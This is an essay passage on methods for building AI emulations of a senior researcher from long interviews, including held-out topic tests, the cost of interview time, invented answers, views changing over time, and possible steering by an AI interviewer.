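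Before the interview, the lab should randomly choose about a quarter of the topics to withhold from the emulation. The emulation never receives the researcher's answers on those topics or any remarks she makes about them elsewhere in the interview. The lab then scores how well the emulation's predictions on those topics capture her deviations from the field's view, once with the rest of the interview and once without it. The difference measures how much the interview helps the emulation predict her views on topics it wasn't given. As with removed topics, the lab should pool results from several researchers before changing its method.

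After the test, the held-back answers can also go into the emulation. A builder should keep the full transcript, since summaries lose some detail, and search it for the passages relevant to each problem.

At five minutes a case, eight hours of interviews would cover 96 cases, and the thinking aloud might take another day. That is a lot of a senior researcher's time, but little compared with two years of work by hundreds of emulations. The sessions would also record where she has no opinion, which her corpus doesn't show. If she says "I don't know" about licensing, an emulation can repeat that instead of making up a view.

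### Invented answers and unknown problems

When asked about a subject she has never considered, the researcher may invent an answer on the spot. If such answers have an error of 20 points instead of 10, asking her directly about a problem removes 200 units of variance rather than 320. The answers are still useful, but the emulation may treat a guess as a firm conviction and build on it for months. The interviewer should ask whether she has thought about the subject before and how sure she is, then repeat some of these questions two weeks later.

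An interview becomes less accurate with age because even considered views change, particularly in a field where a single result can overturn what people expected. On 108 of the 131 survey questions that Park and colleagues could compare with other studies, their participants answered more consistently over two weeks than people in those studies had over two years.

An AI interviewer might also influence her answers. Li and colleagues checked for this and found that people questioned by GPT-4 judged later cases much as other people did. But those conversations lasted five minutes and covered familiar subjects. In eight hours of interviews about open research questions, an interviewer that keeps suggesting the field's usual options could lead her to choose one of them, and the lab would then record it as her own view.

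The hardest limit is that an interviewer can't ask about a problem no one has thought of yet. In 1978, an interviewer could have questioned Robin Warren on everything then known about ulcers without learning what he would make of the bacteria he noticed a year later. A broader question would have come closer, such as what he would do if he saw something that a large study had failed to find. But most scientists would say they would look again, whether or not they would. Watching him examine slides with a few unexplained features might have revealed more, because it would have shown whether he stopped to look.
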